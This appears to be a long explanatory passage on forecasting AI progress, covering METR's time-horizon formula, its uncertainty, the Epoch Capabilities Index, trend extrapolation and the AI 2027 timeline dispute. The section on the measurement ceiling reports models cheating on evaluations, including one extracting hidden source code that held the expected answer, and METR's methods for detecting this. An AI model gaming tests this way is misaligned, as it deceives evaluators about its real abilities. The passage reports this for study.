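Each system has its own h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

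The table uses a horizon of 12 hours, about the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and a slope of 0.6, which is close to what METR's results for that model imply.

| Task length | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.66 to 1 | 40% |
| 167 hours | 0.21 to 1 | 17% |

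The formula also gives numbers for task lengths that nobody has tested, as in the last row. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had no evidence about whether the model could do one in six of the tasks that take a month, or none.

To find h and β, METR looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. If S is the share of a system's attempts at a task that succeeded, the task contributes

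w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

to a total, and METR chooses h and β to make that total as large as possible. The weight w stops large groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families, and each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much.

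### The 80% horizon

People who want to delegate work often care about a higher success rate than 50%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β must equal 4. Solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 11 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similarly large drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of 0.58.

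Because both horizons come from the same curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 METR note by one of the original paper's main authors, points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at very hard tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show how much the trend can depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat each group as having a single length (the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to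 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

The 16 minutes matches the figure Naam calculated for work inside OpenAI. He argues, using 80% success, that growth there has been far slower than the METR trend predicts. If his figure comes from a similar curve, it is an extrapolation from tasks many times longer than 16 minutes, and growth at 50% success would be much faster. The difference in levels is harder to dismiss, because even at 50%, a horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's research tasks is a small fraction of what METR measured on its own tasks months earlier.

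### What the interval covers

METR's 95% intervals come from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, a way of using one set of tasks to imitate many. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw about 80 families at random from the 80 or so in the set, allowing repeats, so that some families appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.
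4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the new h.

After many rounds, METR reports the range containing the middle 95% of the recorded values. It draws whole families first because a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Drawing tasks individually would treat them as separate pieces of evidence and make the range too narrow.

The intervals are wide partly because the curves are flat. If the model in the table succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be nearly 17 hours. A handful of tasks can easily account for a difference of five percentage points.

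In METR's January note, the author says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because they all attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all their scores. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts. It does not allow for errors in the human times or for a curve of the wrong shape. It is also not a forecast, so the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 does not give the probability that the next model will be above 66 hours.

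### How much the modelling choices matter

In its March analysis, METR examined how far its estimates depended on decisions that it could reasonably have made differently.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Using private tasks only | Mostly a change of 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
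| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Removing a mistaken penalty on the slope | Up to 20% lower |

The penalty, which grew with β², was an error in METR's software that made every curve flatter than the results justified. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so their horizons had been too high. METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026.

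A flat curve also distorts the horizon without the penalty. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks have a very large effect on the fit. A failure contributes −6.9 to the total if the curve gave success a probability of 99.9%, but only −2.3 if the curve gave it 90%. The best fit is therefore a flat curve, which gives occasional careless mistakes a higher probability but puts the 50% point too far out. METR also tried a version with the same slope for all models, which predicted the results on left-out families better than any of the alternatives.

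About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Without these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from five AI research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. If METR is right, a few tasks of a kind the model is good at added nearly five hours to its horizon.

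The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they seem, just as the highest scorers on an exam were probably a bit lucky. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. But the method is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

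Nearly all of METR's alternatives lower the recent horizons, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, found a correction that raises them. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. If somebody gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and including such failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so neither choice is obviously right.

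### The measurement ceiling

As systems improve, they fail fewer of METR's tasks, which leaves less evidence about the task length at which their success rate would drop to 50%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its list in May 2026, had a time horizon, as this length is called, of "at least 16 hours". *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from that month, describes the excitement this estimate caused online, despite METR's warning about measurements at that level.

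Cheating makes the problem worse. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches, language models and staff, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

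The highest estimate is well above 167 hours. Accepting it would have resolved the one-month question as "yes" in the summer of 2026, while accepting the lowest would have put the model behind Claude Opus 4.6. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it has an estimate it can defend. That seems a sensible standard for resolving the question too, but it means a forecaster has to predict METR's judgement about cheating as well as the model's ability.

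The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still appeared to be growing exponentially after the change, though models also did worse than people at another of the new tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Longer tasks take more work to time. In January, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Timing three people on a one-month task would take three months of skilled work, and some of the people would probably fail.

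It is also unclear what a one-month task should be. Most projects that take people months involve other people, whereas every task in the set was self-contained. METR's January note asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon should be able to do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with none. It argues that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. So two organisations could each build a reasonable set of month-long tasks and disagree about whether a model had passed the threshold.

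METR has tried at least one measure that doesn't use pass marks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. In the first trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The trial covered only one problem.

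### From horizons to a trend

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Many of the errors that distort individual horizons have little effect on the slope. If all the human times were twice their true length, every horizon would also double, and the line would move up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations in that analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

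This is reassuring about the speed of progress, but less so about when systems will reach a fixed threshold. If the estimated horizons are too high by a factor of two, the record must double one more time than it appears to before it reaches 167 hours. Errors leave the slope unchanged only if they affect all systems equally. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. If researchers consistently overestimated those times, recent models would look too good compared with earlier ones, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 would be an error.

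Changing the tasks can also change the slope. In January 2026 METR introduced *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the shorter doubling time to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models. It suspects that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

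Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven systems on old and new tasks. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. With only seven systems, the 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 2.6, so the difference between the old and new ratios could be very small. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't join the two series as if they were one.

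Even on a single set of tasks, some doublings of the time horizon may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems with a more flexible curve. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the record horizon rose through this range, from about 3.5 minutes to an hour, so some of that growth may have taken less improvement than the chart suggests.

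### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of writing longer tasks, one can combine tests that already exist. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

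where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This helps with the ceiling because no benchmark has to cover the whole range of capability. An easy test can separate two early models, and a hard one can separate two recent models that would both get nearly full marks on the easy test. Models with scores on both tests connect the tests to each other. But when a benchmark is new and nearly every model fails it, the fit can't estimate its difficulty well. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

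The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its α to 1. One unit is then the improvement that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with an α of 2, a one-unit improvement would take a model from 50% to 88%. The published index converts the results to a different zero and unit.

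A single value means little by itself, but differences can be compared with familiar ones. On the paper's scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a jump of 1.05. Ho and colleagues also found a rough conversion into METR's measure:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58).

The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, fairly close to METR's own estimates. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the (logarithmic) horizons of models kept out of the fit. It puts a horizon of 167 hours at 3.74, which is roughly as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 is beyond GPT-4. However, the fit included no models near that level.

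The scale treats capability as one number, which is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the published index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. When Epoch AI uses only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scores 170. When it uses only software benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is three times its overall lead over Fable.

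In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A claim about the speed of progress needs a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Units on the Epoch scale count as equal because Ho and colleagues assumed a particular S-shaped curve. Another curve could put the models in the same order but with different gaps between them.

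METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 depends on this kind of scale. Thomas explains the calculation with invented numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If Anthropic's own capability index rose by 15 points a year and then by 30, the index's growth rate has doubled. Ability is growing twice as fast only if the later points represent as much improvement as the earlier ones.

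A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

### How little the public record connects

A forecaster who thought computing power drives progress would want to see how the time horizon changes with the amount of computing power used in training. That requires systems for which both numbers are public. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and found only seven with both numbers.

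Nineteen of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had no estimate of training compute, including all those released in 2026. All 35 open systems had an estimate, but none had a METR horizon, partly because Costa's record uses only METR's newer measurements. METR's update log lists earlier results for several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Adding these might raise the count above seven, but it wouldn't supply the compute figures that companies have withheld for their best recent systems.

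Costa also found that, of 71 quantitative results such as benchmark scores and field experiments, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. These 52 share the same tasks, scoring and statistical model, so they are not independent confirmations. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 will be too high.

The 73% probably overstates METR's share. Costa's record contains 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which makes 52 results, so each system seems to be counted twice. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so counting each system once would be fairer. METR would then account for 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

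The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the 62 systems partly because they suited an analysis of compute and capability he had hoped to do. The percentages describe those systems and may be quite different for all released systems. The lack of compute figures for recent closed models is less likely to result from his selection, since companies often don't publish them. Forecasters outside the companies therefore tend to plot the time horizon against release dates, which are public, even though time itself doesn't make AI systems more capable.

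## How a trend becomes a forecast date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster extends the line until it crosses a threshold. If the time horizon is H hours now and doubles every D days, it will reach 167 hours after

D × log₂(167/H) days.

The record was about 12 hours in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. It has to double about 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, since log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8.

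### Doubling times and dates

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, which give quite different answers.

| Data used | Doubling time | 95% interval | Record reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 162 to 223 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | none published | January 2027 |

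(The interval for the longest period comes from METR's older tasks, which gave almost the same doubling time.)

The answer to the one-month question is "yes" for any doubling time below about 183 days, so it is "no" only if the doubling time comes from the data since 2019. That month, METR (2026) also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. That is a doubling about every 106 days, which would put the date in March 2027.

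All of these rates predate March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected the error that had inflated recent horizons by more than older ones. The correction lowered horizons by at most 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If it lowered the recent end of the trend line since 2023 by that much and left the 2023 end unchanged, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 137, and the forecast date would move from June to July 2027. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

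An error in the starting value can matter more. If the true horizon in February 2026 was half or twice the estimate, the forecast date moves by one doubling time.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | April 2027 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 24 hours | October 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |

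With a starting value of 24 hours, even the slowest rate gives a "yes". The table assumes that the error affected every system equally and so left the doubling time unchanged.

A factor of two is well within the uncertainty. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which at 131 days per doubling gives dates from July 2026 to November 2027. Starting from a newer model doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. With a start date of late June 2026 and the same doubling time, METR's lowest estimate for this model (11.3 hours) gives November 2027, and its middle estimate (71 hours) gives December 2026.

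Other tests provide some support for the faster rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and a second set of programming problems. These horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. At those rates, the 3.8 doublings needed to go from 12 hours to 167 would end between September 2026 and late December 2027. So METR's software tasks don't seem to be a special case. But the horizons in these other tests were all at most a few hours, so they are weak evidence about growth from 12 hours to 167.

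### What a prediction interval leaves out

A forecaster who extends a line can be wrong about its parameters, such as the doubling time. They can also be wrong to use a straight line instead of some other curve. Even if the curve is right for the past, progress may stop following it.

Statisticians usually attach a *prediction interval* to an extrapolation, which is a range meant to contain the next observation with a stated probability. For a straight line it is

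ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here ŷ is the line's value at the future date x₀, n is the number of past systems, and s is their typical distance from the line. The xᵢ are their release dates, with average x̄, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and the chosen probability. The 1 under the root allows for the next system's deviation from the line. The 1/n allows for error in the line's height. The last term allows for error in its slope, and grows as the forecast goes further beyond the data.

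Suppose 11 record-setting systems came out three months apart, ending in February 2026, and their typical distance from the line was 0.6 of a doubling. (These figures are invented.) If the line passes through 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 475 hours at the end of 2027. With t at 2.26, the 95% interval runs from about 106 to 2,130 hours. The same calculation gives a 92% probability that a record-setting system released then would be above 167 hours.

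This 92% from the regression allows for errors in the parameters and for the usual scatter of systems around the line, but it assumes that the line is straight and that it continues. A forecaster might think there is a 70% probability that both assumptions hold until the end of 2027, and only a 40% probability of "yes" if they don't. Their overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 76%. The regression doesn't provide the 70% or the 40%, so the forecaster has to estimate them.

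METR's intervals for the doubling time, like those for single horizons, reflect only the uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts. They don't reflect uncertainty about which period of data to use. The interval based on data since 2019 starts at 162 days, and the one based on data since 2023 ends at 161 days, so the two don't overlap.

Well-informed people have recently misjudged whether the pace would change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, far less than METR later found at Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only public models could have seen one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. An outsider with only the public data could not have known this,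 however carefully they calculated their interval.

### Four curves that fit the same results

In February 2026 a user of the online forum LessWrong posted a reanalysis of METR's results that tested how much the choice of curve matters. It used an *item response model*, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula, but the reanalysis applied it to individual tasks instead of benchmarks. In METR's method, a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes people. The analyst assumed that longer tasks are harder on average, but let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

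Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard for AI as a typical 4.7-hour task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is about as hard as a typical task of roughly 23 hours. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the human times, which the analyst treated as exact.

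The spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length has little effect on the 50% horizon but can change the 80% horizon a great deal. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The analyst got 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but less than one minute for a task picked at random from those of a given length. Random picks sometimes include very hard tasks, which lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

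The analyst then fitted four curves for how ability changes with release date. A straight line means a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve and a power law both allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth curve levelled off. All four predicted the results almost equally well. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was about 0.067 for each. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. On a second measure, of how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit, the four were within about six points of each other, which the analyst treated as a tie.

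The straight line and the two accelerating curves eventually pass any threshold, but the levelling curve almost never reaches one month, so its forecast for the one-month question is close to a certain "no". The data ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result. Later results may be evidence against the ceiling the analyst found, but a levelling curve with a higher ceiling could also fit them.

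Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit this longer record badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best. When the analyst added the older results, the scores were even closer, within about three points, with a Brier score of 0.064. But the longer record has a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well, and the analyst saw little reason to go back so far. Including the older data makes sense if the same process produced the progress of 2019 and 2025. Otherwise, those data mostly show how an earlier process behaved.

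The choice of curve matters more for distant thresholds. The table starts from 12 hours, the first doubling takes 131 days, and each later doubling is shorter or longer than the one before. The analyst also tried the 125-year threshold as a possible requirement for an AI that automates coding.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 167 hours | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 10% less time | April 2027 | November 2028 |
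| Takes the same time | June 2027 | March 2031 |
| Takes 10% more time | August 2027 | July 2036 |

These curves reach the one-month threshold less than five months apart, and the forecaster's choice of starting value or doubling time can easily matter more than the choice of curve. They reach the 125-year threshold nearly eight years apart.

### Emeralds that are green or grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in the 1950s. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Call a thing *grue* if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. The observations fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

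A forecaster could likewise say that the record doubles every 131 days, or that it does so until January 2027 and then stops. Every measurement before January 2027 fits both hypotheses equally well. The second seems absurd because it mentions an arbitrary date, as does the definition of "grue". Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. The word "bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and applies to things that are blue if first examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

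Goodman thought people should prefer words with a history of use in successful predictions, a history he called *entrenchment*. "Green" has a long one, while "50% time horizon" dates only from 2025. "Doubling time" has a much older record in forecasts about computer chips, but counting that record here requires another judgement of similarity, this time between chips and time horizons.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies Goodman's problem to AI testing. Suppose a model answers a set of legal questions well. One could call this "general legal reasoning" or "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Both fit every answer in the test, but they predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires searching current case law. More questions of the same type may never show which description is right.

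Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases *projectible* if the evidence justifies that particular extension. He wants forecasters and evaluators to state exactly what they are extending, though he doesn't offer a general solution to Goodman's problem. He lists several kinds of evidence that can support an extension. The most direct is a sample from the target cases, but nobody can sample systems that don't exist yet. Evaluators can also deliberately change a feature that might matter, and METR did something like this in January 2026, when changing its tasks shortened the estimated doubling time. They can also repeat the measurement in a new setting, as METR did with mathematics and science. Background knowledge can indicate which differences are likely to matter, but it is scarce when the causes are not understood.

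Reynolds mainly argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain. For example, a forecaster might reason that the record time horizon for public models has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and that progress at Anthropic has since become 1.9 times as fast. The forecaster would then expect the record to double every 47 days and pass 167 hours in August 2026. METR published no such horizon that month. Both figures can be right without supporting the conclusion, because the 89 days describes public models on METR's tasks, while the factor of 1.9 includes unreleased models and uses Anthropic's own index.

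Naam cites a real forecast of this kind by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate depends on the relationship between index scores and time horizons still holding for newer models, some of which METR's tasks could no longer measure reliably.

### Choosing the simplest curve

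A natural response to grue is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. This makes statistical sense because a curve with many parameters can follow the random errors in a small set of measurements, and it will then predict worse than a straight line. METR's January series had only 11 record-setting models, so a curve with six parameters would be hard to justify.

However, simplicity doesn't determine which straight line to draw. A line through the data since 2019 and a line through the data since 2024 each have two parameters, but they give dates 13 months apart. A single line for the whole period seems simpler than a line with a bend, but it fits the recent measurements worse.

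Whether a trend is a straight line also depends on what the forecaster plots. Let n be the number of times the horizon has doubled since the start. If every doubling takes the same time, n plotted against the date is a straight line. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n curves upwards, but 0.9ⁿ is a straight line. A forecaster who usually plotted 0.9ⁿ would think the accelerating trend was the simple one. Few people would choose to plot 0.9ⁿ, and the logarithm of the horizon is more familiar. But familiarity, which is close to what Goodman meant by entrenchment, depends on people's past habits as well as on AI.

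Simplicity is most useful for rejecting hypotheses that nobody has a reason to believe, such as progress stopping in January 2027. Many technologies have grown quickly and then slowed down, so there is some reason to believe the curve will level off, and a forecaster needs a reason other than simplicity to accept or reject that hypothesis.

### Averaging over several curves

Forecasters who can't choose between curves can use all of them. In *model averaging*, each curve gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The forecast is the weighted average of the probabilities that the curves give:

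P("yes") = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ.

Suppose an accelerating curve gives "yes" a probability of 95%, a steady one gives 85%, and one that levels off gives 10%, because some versions of it still reach one month. With equal weights, the average is 63%. A forecaster who expects acceleration and weights the curves 50%, 30% and 20% gets 75%. One who expects progress to level off and weights them 10%, 30% and 60% gets 41%.

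Bayes' rule adjusts the weight on each curve according to how well that curve predicted the data. If the curves predicted the data equally well, the weights don't change, and they still reflect the forecaster's initial judgement about which curve is right.

Equal weights don't avoid this, for the same reason that the principle of indifference didn't. If the forecaster includes a second accelerating curve, as the LessWrong analyst did, and both give 95%, the equally weighted average rises from 63% to 71%, even though the new curve adds no evidence about AI. The average also covers only the curves on the list, so a forecaster who thinks progress might follow none of them has to reserve some weight for that possibility and decide what it implies.

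Averaging is still better than choosing one curve and ignoring the others. The final number then reflects uncertainty about which curve is right, and readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

### The dispute over AI 2027's model

These problems all came up in a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario came with a model of when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon. It assigned a probability of about 40–45% to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

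A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this assumption implies. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings never exceeds 10T. With the model's central value of 4.5 months for T, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

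The forecasters replied that if the starting horizon is much shorter, the first doubling should take longer, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it requires the forecaster to know how the doubling time changes with capability. Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, relied partly on his own experience of how much harder coding projects become as they get longer, which he said was not strong evidence.

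The forecasters' main argument for faster-than-exponential growth was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers build such an AI at some finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal doubted that horizons would ever become infinite. Even if they do, the argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

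titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but one curve reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. A further comparison used six curves, none of which titotal endorsed. They reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder at very different times. Nikola Jurkovic's threshold was an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years.

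| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

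The two fastest curves now look wrong, at least for public models, because Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours in early 2026. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. They had never claimed that only one curve fit the data.

They also accepted several criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. The model included a speedup from AI's help with research, but a programming error made the speedup too large too early. When run backwards, the model implied that AI tools had once slowed research down. Fixing the error made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with other corrections, including some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

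For their preferred version of the model, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen, partly on the basis of the fit, instead of the curve itself. The forecasters agreed that their description had been unclear, and later dropped RE-Bench from the model. They also apologised for publishing a graph that looked like the model's output but came from separate code, which contained an error.

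Lifland still defended the model as the "least bad" one available. He argued that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive. Someone who ignores the question when choosing whether to go to law school, for example, in effect assumes that AGI is far away. He thought a model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

titotal objected to people basing life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland broadly agreed with the advice but found it hard to apply without probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years, or it could mean taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and these lead to very different plans.

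One commenter replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, and mentioned an influential economics paper on government debt that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error. Another suggested using a wide range of models, including some where progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's model very little weight.

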